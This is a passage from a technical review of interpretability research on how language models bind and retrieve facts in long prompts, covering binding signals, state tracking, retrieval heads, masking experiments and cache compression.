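The model could also have answered "pie" because the patched vector already contained the finished answer. To rule this out, they replaced the counterfactual answer with a word missing from the original prompt, such as "cod". A vector containing the finished answer would still make the model answer "cod", but a pointer wouldn't, because the original prompt has no "cod" to retrieve. The model didn't answer "cod" when they patched the chosen layer, but it did when they patched the next one. So the chosen layer held a pointer, and the next layer held the retrieved word.

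Replacing the word asked about with one that wasn't in the original disabled the lexical signal in the same way. In both cases the model relied on the positional signal instead, and its answers were scattered around the right place in the list.

### When the answer comes before its key

The question "Who loves tea?" creates a difficulty for the lexical signal. The answer, "Tim", comes before "tea", the key that identifies it. A lexical lookback would need the address "tea" at the position of "Tim", but the causal mask prevents "Tim" from receiving information about a later word. The model can get around this with a reflexive pointer:

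1. At "tea" in the list, the model attends back to "Tim" and stores a pointer to him.
2. At "tea" in the question, it attends to the earlier "tea" and fetches the pointer.
3. The pointer moves to the last position, where a head uses it to find "Tim". The address there depends only on "Tim" itself, so the mask is no obstacle.

The model could also use a positional signal to find "Tim", since the name's place in the list doesn't depend on later words. The reflexive pointer becomes important when that signal is too imprecise.

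Attention knockout in Gemma-2 2B supports this account. Gur-Arieh and colleagues stopped the key word in the question from attending to its earlier mention and to the token after that mention. When the answer came before the key, blocking this attention in layers 8 to 12 reduced accuracy to 6%. When the answer came after the key, the word in the question needed much less information from the list, and accuracy was still 90% when it could not attend to any of the listed items in any layer. The last position did need to attend to the word in the question, and blocking that connection in layers 11 to 16 reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%.

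How much the model relied on each signal also depended on the order of the words. In groups of three items, the reflexive signal dominated when the answer was the first item, and the lexical signal dominated when it was the last. Both contributed when it was the middle one.

### A mixture of three signals

The study covered nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine did two tasks, and two of them did all ten. In lists of 20 groups, the positional signal largely determined the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many other answers in the middle matched none of the three signals exactly but came from groups close to the one the positional signal indicated, so the signal often picks a neighbouring group there.

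Lists with more groups also contain more tokens, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists to the length of the 20-group prompts. Padding changed the results little, which suggests that the number of competing groups blurs the positional signal more than the number of tokens does.

They summarised the mixture in an equation for the score of each group $i$:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

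Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to. The first term is a bell curve around $i_P$, so neighbouring groups also get some support. The curve's width $\sigma$ varies with position in the list. The other two terms support one group each. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In the patched example, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. Suppose that $\sigma = 1$, $w_{\text{pos}} = 5$, $w_{\text{lex}} = 2$ and $w_{\text{ref}} = 0.5$ for every group. These weights are invented.

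| Answer | Positional | Lexical | Reflexive | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ale | 1.21 | 2 | 0 | 3.21 | 64% |
| jam | 1.99 | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 19% |
| pie | 1.21 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.71 | 14% |
| tea | 0.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 | 3% |

Without the patch, all three signals point to group 4. The same weights then give "tea" a probability of 94%.

To fit the equation for Gemma-2 2B, the researchers patched 150 prompts for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They compared the predicted probabilities with the model's own on a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). On a task about musicians, the mixture scored 0.95 on average. A model that put all its probability on the group at $i_P$ scored 0.44, lower than the 0.5 scored by giving every group the same probability.

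Comparing 0.95 with 0.44 understates how much position contributes, because the weaker model allows no blurring at all. A bell curve around $i_P$ alone scored between 0.69 and 0.84, depending on which item the question asked for. Removing the positional term from the mixture lowered its score to about 0.67. Position is therefore a large part of the explanation once the model allows for blurring.

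The equation also leaves out some interactions. For example, the lexical signal was stronger when it pointed near $i_P$ and weaker when it pointed near $i_R$. The fit describes prompts in which patching made the signals disagree, whereas they agree in ordinary prompts.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also inserted filler sentences between the groups, up to about 10,000 tokens in total. In Gemma-2 2B, the three signals remained recognisable, but the lexical signal weakened and the model relied slightly more on position. The positional signal also became less precise, and with the most filler it almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this could help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long prompts.

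### How positional encoding changes the mixture

The nine models all apply rotary encoding in every layer, while many newer ones treat position differently in different layers. Enouen and Galhotra repeated the patching test on 22 models to see whether this changes the mixture. Thirteen used uniform rotary encoding and nine were hybrids. Some hybrids use different rotary settings in windowed and global layers, while others have layers with no positional encoding. The researchers used lists of 20 groups, with 1,000 samples for each of 29 combinations of task and question. For each model, they counted the answers that followed the positional (P), lexical (L) and reflexive (R) signals, and computed a positional ratio:

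$$r_{\text{pos}} = \frac{P}{L+R}.$$

The ratio was at least 0.59 in every uniform model and at most 0.53 in every hybrid, ranging from 0.28 for Gemma-4 2B to 1.85 for Qwen2.5 72B. Position was the most common of the three signals in every uniform model and in none of the hybrids.

The gap between the groups is narrow, however, and it appears only when results from all the tasks are combined. The ratio also leaves out answers that match none of the signals, which were 43% of Qwen3 1.7B's answers. In the earlier study, many such answers came from an imprecise positional signal. Counting all of them as positional, which is an extreme assumption, would put the hybrid SmolLM3 (1.56) above the uniform Gemma-2 9B (1.25). The general shift away from position looks more reliable than the clear boundary between the groups.

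Models from different companies also differ in training data and size, so Enouen and Galhotra compared three 665-million-parameter models trained with the same settings. One used rotary encoding and unrestricted attention in every layer. In the other two, half the layers could attend only to the last 128 tokens. One of these two kept rotary encoding in every layer, and the other removed it from the global layers, where attention was unrestricted. The table gives results for versions trained on texts of 16,000 tokens.

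| Measure | Uniform rotary | Windowed, rotary everywhere | Windowed, no encoding in global layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positional ratio | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Probe identifies a group's place in the list | 94.8% | 91.6% | 82.7% |
| Probe identifies the paired object | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.4% |
| Several values for one key | 35.0% | 44.0% | 80.8% |
| Values for several keys | 35.0% | 38.4% | 85.7% |
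| One of four keys, no words in common | 97.0% | 92.6% | 88.2% |
| One of four keys, two of four words in common | 84.6% | 75.4% | 57.4% |

Windowed attention alone didn't make the model less positional, but also removing rotary encoding from the global layers halved the ratio. The probes suggest this is because the layers with positional encoding attend to only 128 tokens, while the layers that attend to the whole list have no encoding from which to compute a group's place. Information about the objects was unaffected. Enouen and Galhotra predict that shorter windows would make the shift larger, but they haven't tested this.

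The controlled experiment measured the signals on only one task, finding which box holds an object, because the small models did badly on most other tasks. All three models relied mainly on the lexical signal. Removing the encoding strengthened that preference, so the experiment doesn't reproduce the change in dominant signal seen in the larger models.

In the lower half of the table, the model with no encoding in its global layers was much better at returning several values from a long text, but worse at returning one value while ignoring those of similar keys. In the last two rows, the text contained four keys, each made of four hyphenated words, and the question asked for the value of one key. Enouen and Galhotra attribute this trade-off to the shift in signals, since matching by content helps the model find everything relevant but makes similar keys easier to confuse.

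This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The windowed model with rotary encoding everywhere also did worse on similar keys, although its signals hadn't shifted. At 32,000 tokens, about half of its wrong answers contained none of the four values, so it seems to have failed in a different way. The uniform model made fewer errors than the model without global encoding, but in most of them it too returned a competing key's value. Similar keys should also make it harder to match the key in the question to a place in the list, which the model has to do before it can use a positional signal.

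The results may not hold for linear hybrids, which replace some attention layers with a compressed running state. Three such models had positional ratios between 0.59 and 0.72. In two of them, nearly half the answers matched none of the signals, so those two models may retrieve facts in some other way.

### When the facts change

Each pair in these lists stays the same throughout the prompt. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies prompts that describe the contents of seven boxes and then describe objects being put in, taken out, or moved between boxes. The prompt ends with a phrase such as "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete. Most of the analysis used CodeLlama-13B.

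They first tested whether the model keeps an up-to-date record of all the boxes. One set of linear probes used the last position to predict which box each object was in. For objects mentioned in the prompt, accuracy stayed below 30%, compared with about 12% by chance. A second set predicted only whether an object was in the box the question was about. Its accuracy was close to 90%, compared with 50% by chance. The last position therefore represents the contents of that box much better than the contents of the other boxes.

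The model also doesn't seem to update that box one operation at a time from layer to layer. If it did, probes for the box's earlier states should have worked best in earlier layers, but they didn't. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model gathers the relevant descriptions and operations in parallel once it has identified which box the question is about.

A linear probe can miss information that is spread over many positions or encoded nonlinearly, so these results don't exclude a fuller record. But probes on the phrases describing each operation also failed to find the updated contents, which makes such a record less likely. CodeLlama appears instead to compute the current state when it reaches the question.

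The model processes an instruction to put an object in a box much as it processes the original description of the boxes' contents. In path patching experiments, heads had similar roles in both cases and passed information about an object's place in the prompt through largely the same directions in the residual stream. Many of the early heads that bind objects to boxes differed between the two cases, but they could partly replace each other.

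Removal works less reliably. When a prompt removes a jar from Box 2, the model seems to mark the jar as removed without restricting the mark to that box. Three results support this:

- Removing an object lowered its rank among possible answers even when the question was about another box.
- Probes could detect the removal at both the object and the box number. Erasing this information at the object often brought the object back into the answer, while erasing it at the box number did not.
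- The explanation correctly predicted errors in prompts that the original test set didn't include.

For the third result, Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of prompts, 300 of each. The table gives the share of each kind in which the model wrongly treated the object as removed altogether.

| What the prompt does | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Removes an object from a box that doesn't contain it, then asks about the box that does | 84% | 49% |
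| Puts the same kind of object in two boxes, removes it from one, then asks about the other | 56% | 27% |
| Removes an object, puts it in another box, then asks about that box | 62% | 1% |

Erasing the mark in the best single layer corrected 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two rows. In the third row, it corrected 24% for CodeLlama and 50% for Llama. Tang and colleagues suggest that the third row also requires the model to put the operations in order, which erasing the mark can't help with. If the model treated preferences the same way, adding "Pete has given up tea" to the running example could make it less likely to answer that Tim loves tea.

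### From templates to ordinary documents

The original box prompts never contain two objects of the same kind, so a model can mark an object as removed from every box and still answer correctly. High accuracy on templated prompts can therefore come from a crude mechanism rather than careful tracking. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* raises a related concern.

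According to a 2026 paper, circuit studies show that transformers have the machinery to track entities, but not that they use it to understand ordinary language.

Some of the evidence extends beyond a single template. Feng and Steinhardt's labels transferred between tasks, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern when they chose each group's wording at random from 12 variants. The separate signals also fit the box-finding heads that Lee and colleagues examined, which used different directions for an object's place in the list and for its identity. So we can reasonably expect these signals in ordinary documents too.

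How much each signal contributes there is much less certain. The padding in the 10,000-token test was written to contain nothing the model would need to bind, while the text between two facts in a real report is full of other people and things. Adding competing groups blurs the positional signal more than adding length does, so this padding probably makes the task too easy.

It is also unclear what the positional signal would refer to in a real document. Tim is in the fourth group of a list, but a long report might mention him forty times, sometimes as "he", with a different fact each time. The lexical signal would then match many positions, and "the fourth group" would have no obvious meaning.

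*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) gave two entities different colours and trained probes to read the colours at one entity's position. That entity's own colours were only slightly easier to decode than the other's, by 0.07 in a Qwen model and 0.09 in a Pythia model, and this difference disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. The paper concludes that the model rereads a binding from its source when a question requires it. In a long document, a probe placed far from the original statement could therefore miss a binding that the model can still use.

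## Finding the attention heads that fetch facts from long prompts

Once a model has identified which fact a question asks for, at least one attention head has to move that fact to the end of the prompt. Wu and colleagues find these retrieval heads by counting how often each head attends most to the word in the prompt that the model is about to write.

### Counting copies

The procedure uses needle-in-a-haystack prompts and gives every head in the model a score.

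1. Let the model answer the question about the needle, one token at a time.
2. At each step, note the generated token and the position that receives most of the head's attention.
3. Count the token as copied if it meets two conditions. The token must occur in the needle, and the position with the most attention must lie inside the needle and hold that same token.
4. Divide the number of needle tokens the head copied by the number of tokens in the needle. The result is the head's retrieval score for this test.
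5. Average the scores over the roughly 600 tests described earlier, which vary the needle, the text length and the depth.
6. Call the head a retrieval head if its average exceeds 0.1.

If $k$ is the set of needle tokens and $g_h$ the set of tokens that head $h$ copied, the score for one test is

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}.$$

Suppose the needle is "The meeting with Lena is on Thursday at noon." It has ten tokens, counting the full stop, and the model repeats it word for word. The table shows invented weights for one head at four of the ten steps.

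| Token generated | Position with the most attention | Weight there | Copied? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | "on" in the needle | 0.62 | Yes |
| "Thursday" | "Thursday" in the needle | 0.35 | Yes |
| "at" | First token of the prompt | 0.81 | No |
| "noon" | "noon" in the needle | 0.90 | Yes |

If the head also copies the other six tokens, it has copied nine out of ten, and its score is 0.9.

The weight of 0.35 on "Thursday" counts as much as the weight of 0.90 on "noon", because the score depends only on which position has the highest weight. The score also doesn't measure what the head's OV part writes, so a head could score well while adding little to the answer. An induction head can also pass the test from the second word onwards, since it attends to whatever followed the current word earlier in the text. A high score therefore makes a head a candidate, and masking the head is needed to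 test whether the model depends on it.

### A small set that survives further training

Wu and colleagues tested models from the Llama 2, Yi, Qwen1.5 and Mistral families. In each, about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, and 45% to 73% never copied a needle token.

Heads that behave differently can have the same average score. A head that copies one word of a ten-word needle in every test scores 0.1, as does a head that copies the whole needle in one test out of ten. Wu and colleagues therefore also measured how often each head copied at least one token. In every test, 12 heads did so in a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 36 in a 6-billion-parameter Yi model. Weaker heads responded only to certain words or contexts. With the needle about San Francisco, for example, some heads copied "eating a sandwich" and others "in Dolores park".

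Further training leaves the set mostly unchanged. The scores of a base model's heads correlated above 0.8 with those of models derived from it, whether developers had trained them on longer texts, tuned them for chat or expanded them into a mixture of experts. The correlation between model families was below 0.1, which one would expect in any case because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so the fifth head of one model doesn't correspond to the fifth head of a model trained separately.

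To check whether the models depend on these heads, the researchers masked them and tested the models on new needles. With the top 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores far less. As the researchers masked more of the top heads, the models first lost details, recalling the sandwich but not the park, and later invented fluent answers, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge.

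Retrieval heads also matter for more realistic questions. Wu and colleagues took recent news articles, which Mistral-7B-Instruct could not have seen in training, and had GPT-4 write questions that were each about a single paragraph. Masking retrieval heads lowered F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, by 9.2% and 23.1% in the two results they report. Masking random heads had no significant effect.

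Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral on general-knowledge questions, questions that combine several facts, and arithmetic word problems. Masking retrieval heads barely changed its accuracy when it gave only an answer, but lowered it a lot when it wrote out its reasoning first. They suggest that the model draws bare answers mostly from knowledge in its weights, but keeps referring back to the question when it writes out its reasoning. This is plausible for general knowledge but less so for the word problems, whose numbers appear only in the prompt. Mistral may have solved so few of those without written reasoning that masking could not lower its accuracy much.

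### Facts that the model doesn't repeat word for word

Suppose a document states that Lena and Tom will meet "the day before Friday", and the question asks which day they will meet. The right answer, "Thursday", appears nowhere in the document, so a head that found the sentence and passed on its content would get a retrieval score of zero.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, remove the requirement to copy. They measure how much attention the tokens of the question pay to the passages needed to answer it. If $q$ is the question, $D^*$ the set of relevant passages and $a^h_{t \to d}$ the attention weight of head $h$ from token $t$ to token $d$, the score is

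$$\text{query score}(h) = \frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t \in q}\ \sum_{d \in D^*} a^h_{t \to d}.$$

Suppose the three tokens in "Which day?" give the relevant passage 0.02, 0.40 and 0.30 of their attention. The head's score is then 0.72 / 3 = 0.24. Someone has to mark the relevant passages, but the score can be calculated without knowing the answer or having the model generate any text.

Zhang and colleagues also replaced the artificial needles with natural material from 70 examples in LongMemEval, a test of whether chat assistants can remember long conversations. The irrelevant passages in such data resemble the relevant ones, so a head has to distinguish between them to score well.

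The two methods select rather different heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, the top 32 by each method have only 8 in common. That is still more than chance would predict, since two random selections of 32 would share one on average. When the researchers masked the 32 query-focused heads, the model failed the needle test almost completely. Masking the 32 copying heads did much less harm, although the researchers had used the needle test to find them.

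One reason may be that the query score measures attention while the model reads the question, whereas the copying score measures it while the model writes the answer. The heads selected by the query score may need to identify the right passage before those selected by the copying score can copy from it. However, the experiment doesn't establish this order, and it changed both the score and the data at once.

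A practical test suggests that the query score identifies useful heads. Zhang and colleagues used 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B to rank the parts of a long chat history by relevance. To correct for positions that attract attention regardless of the question, they subtracted the score each part received when the question was "N/A". The top ten results contained 91.8% of the relevant parts, compared with 85.3% when they used all the model's heads. But masking 32 heads together shows only their combined effect.

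### Different heads for different words

Wu and colleagues had seen that weaker heads respond only to some words. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this variation undermines the idea of a fixed set of retrieval heads. They applied the two copying conditions separately to each generated token. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a long random code, which no model could have learned in training.

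In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads copied at a typical step, though the number varied widely. The active heads also changed a good deal from one step to the next. The Jaccard similarity between the sets of active heads at neighbouring steps, which is the number of heads the two sets share divided by the number of distinct heads in both combined, averaged 0.28. Over all steps, 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once.

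Lin and colleagues then compared the active heads with a fixed list of the heads that copied most often overall. The similarity was 0.35 for the top 20 heads and fell to 0.12 for the top 100. They conclude that even a longer fixed list misses most of the active heads.

The numbers instead suggest that the fixed list included most of the active heads. If all 13 active heads were among the top 100, the two sets would share 13 of 100 distinct heads, so the similarity would be only 0.13. The measured value of 0.124 is close to that maximum. Assuming the averages cover the same steps, the fixed list included at least 95% of the active heads in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 89% in each of the other four models. The similarity falls as the list grows because most of the extra heads are inactive at any given step.

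So the model seems to use a small part of a fairly stable pool of heads for each word. The pool contains about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, more than the early results suggested, and a list of 20 omits roughly a third of the heads active at a typical step. The total of 238 exaggerates the difference, because it includes any head that copies even one token.

Lin and colleagues also let the model generate each token, identified the heads that had copied it, masked those heads and generated the token again. Llama-3.1-8B then failed almost every needle test, whereas masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list caused many fewer failures. The comparison favours token-by-token masking, because that method chooses heads after seeing which ones copied the token, while the fixed list will include some idle heads and miss some active ones.

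As the researchers masked more of the active heads, between 4.5 and 7 previously idle heads from the top 20 began to copy in their place. Accuracy still fell from 100% to zero once they masked 20 heads at each step. The backup heads evidently could not reproduce the whole code, though a single wrong character counted as a failure.

Choosing heads step by step had a mostly small advantage on a task with real questions. Lin and colleagues used five heads to select the parts of the text available to the model as it answered HotpotQA questions, which require several facts. A small network predicted the best five heads for each step.

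| Model | Exact answers, heads chosen at each step | Exact answers, fixed heads |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.6% | 39.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 28.4% | 27.8% |
| Phi-4-mini | 20.2% | 18.6% |

With ten heads instead of five, the difference in Llama-3.1-8B shrank to 0.6 points.

The network could predict the heads because the model's last-layer vector contains information about which ones are active. That vector also correlated strongly with the heads active one or two steps later, which Lin and colleagues interpret as planning. A simpler explanation is that the vector encodes that the model is partway through reciting a code, which would also help predict the next few steps.

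### Slow rotations

In the preprint *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, independent researcher Bayram (2026) examined how retrieval heads depend on rotary encoding (RoPE), which rotates some pairs of entries in the queries and keys quickly and others slowly. A setting called the base determines how slow the slowest rotations are, and developers usually raise it to prepare a model for longer texts. Bayram asked whether a high base prevents retrieval heads from forming.

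| Model | RoPE base | Retrieval heads | Share of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10,000 | 42 | 4.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 500,000 | 47 | 4.6% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 500,000 | 87 | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1,000,000 | 59 | 7.5% |

The models with a higher base have more retrieval heads. They also differ in training data and design, so the table can't show the effect of the base alone.

The stronger result concerns the slowest pairs, which barely turn over a few thousand tokens, so a match between a query and a distant key survives in them. Chiang and Yogatama had found that masking these entries in retrieval heads harms answers about long texts. Bayram repeated the test with more controls on prompts of 4,096 tokens, changing the 30 strongest retrieval heads in OLMo 2 together. Setting the slowest 32 of each head's 128 entries to zero reduced accuracy on the needle test from 100% to 18%, while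 setting 32 random entries to zero left it at 98%.

A milder version that changed only the 16 slowest entries reduced accuracy to 88.5%. The same change in other heads from the same layers had no effect, and the model's predictions of ordinary text became only slightly worse. In Qwen2.5, zeroing these 16 entries in the retrieval heads reduced accuracy to 31%. The damage was less specific, since changing the other heads also lowered accuracy by 8 points and the measure of error on ordinary text rose by 10%.

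The result depends heavily on how many heads the experiment changes. In Mistral-7B, changing 31% of the detected heads had almost no effect, but changing all of them lowered accuracy by 69 points. Someone who changed only 31% might have concluded that Mistral doesn't use the slow pairs.

Bayram's experiments also show that the list of retrieval heads depends heavily on the test. Most of the experiments used a quick method that checks only where a head attends just before the answer begins. The overlap between the heads chosen this way and those chosen by a stricter copying score was 47% in OLMo 2 and only 22% in Qwen2.5. But in Qwen2.5 and Mistral, zeroing the slow entries was at least as harmful when Bayram chose the heads with the stricter score. The general finding is therefore more certain than the identity of any particular retrieval head.

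### Fewer, wider heads

The share of heads that fetch facts also depends on how a designer divides the model's attention into heads. In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) trained models from scratch that differed only in the number and width of the heads in their full-attention layers. Halving the number of heads and doubling their width leaves the parameter count, computation and key-value cache size unchanged.

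They tested the models on 13 tasks from RULER, a set of retrieval tests, with prompts of about 4,000 to 256,000 tokens. The table gives the results after training on long texts.

| Width of each head | RULER score, 0.6 billion parameters | RULER score, 3 billion parameters | Retrieval heads in the smaller model | Share of its full-attention heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 7.0 | 7% |
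| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 8.3 | 17% |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 6.3 | 26% |

The number of retrieval heads hardly changed as the total number of heads fell, so their share rose. The heads also became wider, so the design with the widest heads used over three times as many dimensions for retrieval as the one with the narrowest. A figure such as "5% of heads" is therefore a poor measure of how much of a model is involved in retrieval unless the width of the heads is also given.

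The scores are less certain. The smaller model's scores are averages of three runs, which varied enough that the ranges of the three designs overlapped. The larger model had only one run per design. Still, the widest heads had the best average at every prompt length in both model sizes, and performance on short tasks didn't drop.

Widening only the queries and keys raised the smaller model's average score to 37.8, while widening only the values left it at 31.3. This suggests that narrow heads have more trouble finding the right position than copying its content.

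Tokui and colleagues also compared the smaller models before and after training on long texts. Nearly all the original retrieval heads remained retrieval heads, which agrees with the earlier finding that further training preserves them. When the researchers froze the attention matrices during this training, the models with the widest heads still gained 7.4 points and those with the narrowest gained nothing. Training the attention matrices as well added about 2 points in each case. Most of the benefit of wide heads therefore came from changes to other parts of the network, such as the embeddings and MLPs that supply the heads with their inputs.

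### Images and layer-matched controls

A model that answers a question about a photograph can't copy its answer from the prompt, so the copying score doesn't apply. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead used the query-focused score and subtracted each head's attention to the evidence when the question is "N/A". They studied six Qwen and Gemma models that accept text and images, and considered only the global layers in Gemma.

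Between 4.4% and 10.2% of heads accounted for half of the total positive score. This is a different measure from the share of heads scoring above 0.1, so the two ranges aren't directly comparable.

The masking experiments on Qwen3-VL-8B include a layer-matched control, which many earlier studies lacked. It masks random heads from the same layers as the retrieval heads, with the same number in each layer. The control is needed because retrieval heads are concentrated in certain layers. If those layers are important for other reasons, masking any heads there will do more harm than masking random heads from across the network. The table shows results for a task in which the model has to choose which of several pictures appeared in a long prompt.

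| Heads masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.0% |
| 58 random heads | 35.7% |
| 58 random heads from the same layers | 22.8% |
| 58 detected heads | 0.0% |

Masking the detected heads lowers accuracy by 55 points, while masking other heads in the same layers lowers it by 32. Only the 23-point difference is clearly specific to the detected heads, although the true difference could be greater because accuracy can't fall below zero.

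A score of zero is surprising, because a model that could no longer use the picture should still guess correctly sometimes. The masked model may have stopped choosing any of the options. On other tasks it sometimes replied that it lacked the necessary information, or repeated a phrase until it reached the length limit. On questions about long documents, masking the top 5% of heads caused such repetition in 6% of answers, and masking the top 10% caused it in 28%. Some of the damage from masking is therefore to the model's general ability to produce answers.

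Li and colleagues used a narrower intervention, which is a better test. They applied attention knockout only to the detected heads, leaving them working but stopping them from carrying information from the evidence to the question and the answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 20.6% when the evidence was text, and from 55% to zero when it was a picture. They report no comparison with the same block in random heads, but the detected heads can at least still perform any other functions they have.

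Masking the heads only while the model generated its answer did much less harm than masking them throughout. The heads evidently retrieve some information while the model is processing the prompt, as one would expect if retrieval starts with the question's tokens.

Many of these heads existed before the model could process images. When Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-VL-8B with the text-only Qwen3-8B, 46 of the 58 top heads for finding text were the same. Across the six models, the top heads for text overlapped with those for pictures by 51% on average, and with those for pictures of text by 79%. The choice of heads therefore seems to depend more on the content being retrieved than on whether it arrives as an image.

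The set of top heads also changes with prompt length. On average, only 60% of the top heads for pictures at 8,000 tokens were still top heads at 128,000 tokens, as were 71% of the top heads for text. The heads detected at 8,000 tokens still mattered in longer prompts. Masking them in Qwen3-VL-8B reduced text retrieval to 9.1% in prompts of over 100,000 tokens.

The contrast with Bayram's results shows why the choice of task matters for controls. Masking 87 random heads in OLMo 2 left its accuracy at 100%, while masking 58 random heads in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered accuracy by 19 points. A model that finds a short passphrase every time can get somewhat worse at retrieval before its accuracy drops, so an easy needle test can make random masking look harmless.

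### Keeping full memory for a few heads

If only some heads fetch distant facts, the others shouldn't need to keep the distant text in memory. Wu and colleagues proposed using this to shrink the key-value cache, which takes up more than 50 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens in Llama 2 7B.

Suppose 5% of the heads keep all 100,000 tokens, and the rest keep only 1,000, including the first few tokens as attention sinks. The average per head is then

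$$0.05 \times 100{,}000 + 0.95 \times 1{,}000 = 5{,}950,$$

or about 6% of the full cache. This reduces 50 gigabytes to 3.

In newer models the saving is smaller, because several query heads share one set of keys and values. If even one head in a group is a retrieval head, the model must keep the full memory for the whole group. Bayram found that retrieval heads are spread across many groups. In Llama 3.1 8B, they make up 4.6% of the heads but occur in about an eighth of the groups. In Qwen2.5 7B, they make up 7.5% of the heads but occur in about a quarter of the groups.

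Two later projects have put the idea into practice. Work by Xiao and colleagues from 2025, cited by Bayram, keeps the full context only for retrieval heads. HeadKV, a 2024 method by Fu and colleagues, allocates memory to each head according to its retrieval and reasoning scores. Lin and colleagues describe the method and report that it did much better than methods that allocate memory layer by layer.

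Masking shows that a model needs its retrieval heads. Compression of this kind tests another part of the theory, that only those heads need access to distant text, by shortening the memory of all the others. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need any other head to reach back to the fact.

The result depends on which list of heads the designer uses. A list based only on copying would shorten the memory of most of the query-focused heads that Zhang and colleagues found, and might cause failures on questions that require more than repeating text from the prompt. Lin and colleagues warn that a fixed list may also leave out heads that are rarely active but matter for particular words. They suggest predicting which heads are needed at each step and fetching only those heads' memory.

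### Training against a masked copy

Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, use retrieval heads to improve a model. If these heads help it to use long prompts, its answers without them should show what bad use of the prompt looks like. Their method, RetMask, trains the model to avoid such answers:

1. Find the retrieval heads with the copying score. The threshold was 0.1 for Llama 3.1 8B, which gave 40 heads, and 0.05 for Qwen3 8B, which gave 79.
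2. Make a copy of the model in which these heads contribute nothing.
3. Let both versions answer the same ordinary chat requests.
4. Train the original to prefer its own answers to those of the masked copy. They use direct preference optimization, which makes preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones.

Ma and Okazaki evaluated the results on HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks. For comparison, they also took the rejected answers from other sources. The scores are for prompts of 128,000 tokens.

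| Source of the rejected answers | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 46.40 | 44.73 |
| Copy without retrieval heads (RetMask) | 48.68 | 45.62 |
| Copy without the same number of other heads | 47.19 | 45.48 |
| Copy without random heads | 47.04 | 45.86 |
| A smaller model | 47.53 | 45.51 |

RetMask raised Llama's score by 2.28 points. Masking other heads raised it by 0.79, so about a third of the improvement doesn't depend on choosing retrieval heads. The rest appeared mainly in tasks that require finding and comparing passages. The score for ranking passages by relevance rose from 13.7 to 18.2, and the score for supporting statements with citations rose from 3.1 to 5.3. The score on artificial recall tasks hardly changed, but it was already 95.

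The training requests averaged only 64 tokens, so the model wasn't being trained on long documents. Training also raised the retrieval scores of the 40 masked heads, which it was meant to change, by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. This makes it more likely that the improvement came from better retrieval and not just from extra training.

The results for Qwen3 are much weaker evidence. At 128,000 tokens, masking random heads worked slightly better than RetMask. At 8,000 tokens, RetMask raised Qwen3's score by 0.6 points, while random masking lowered it by about 3. Ma and Okazaki suggest that retrieval in Qwen3 is spread over more heads, so the masked copy can compensate and its answers are less instructive. They also found gains in two versions of Olmo 3 and report that models with more concentrated retrieval scores tend to benefit more. Four models are too few to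 establish that pattern, especially because the detection test is less suited to the Olmo version that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

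## Finding where several facts are combined

Even if retrieval heads can reach all three prices in the prompt about Lena's ticket, lunch and book, the model still has to add 4, 7 and 12 somewhere. It can add them at the last position, store a subtotal at an earlier token, or write "4 + 7 = 11, and 11 + 12 = 23" and take the answer from its own text.

### Adding clues at the last position

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied how Pythia-2.8b completes prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". The answer comes from training, but the model has to combine two clues from the prompt, the subject (the Colosseum) and the relation (country). The researchers calculated how much each component's output directly raised the logit of each word, and split each head's contribution by the tokens it had read. They found four kinds of contribution:

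- Subject heads read mainly from the subject and promote words linked to it, such as "Italy" and "Rome".
- Relation heads read mainly from the relation and promote many countries, whatever the subject.
- Mixed heads do both.
- MLPs at the last position also promote many countries, without favouring the right one.

None of these needs to identify the answer alone, as these invented contributions show:

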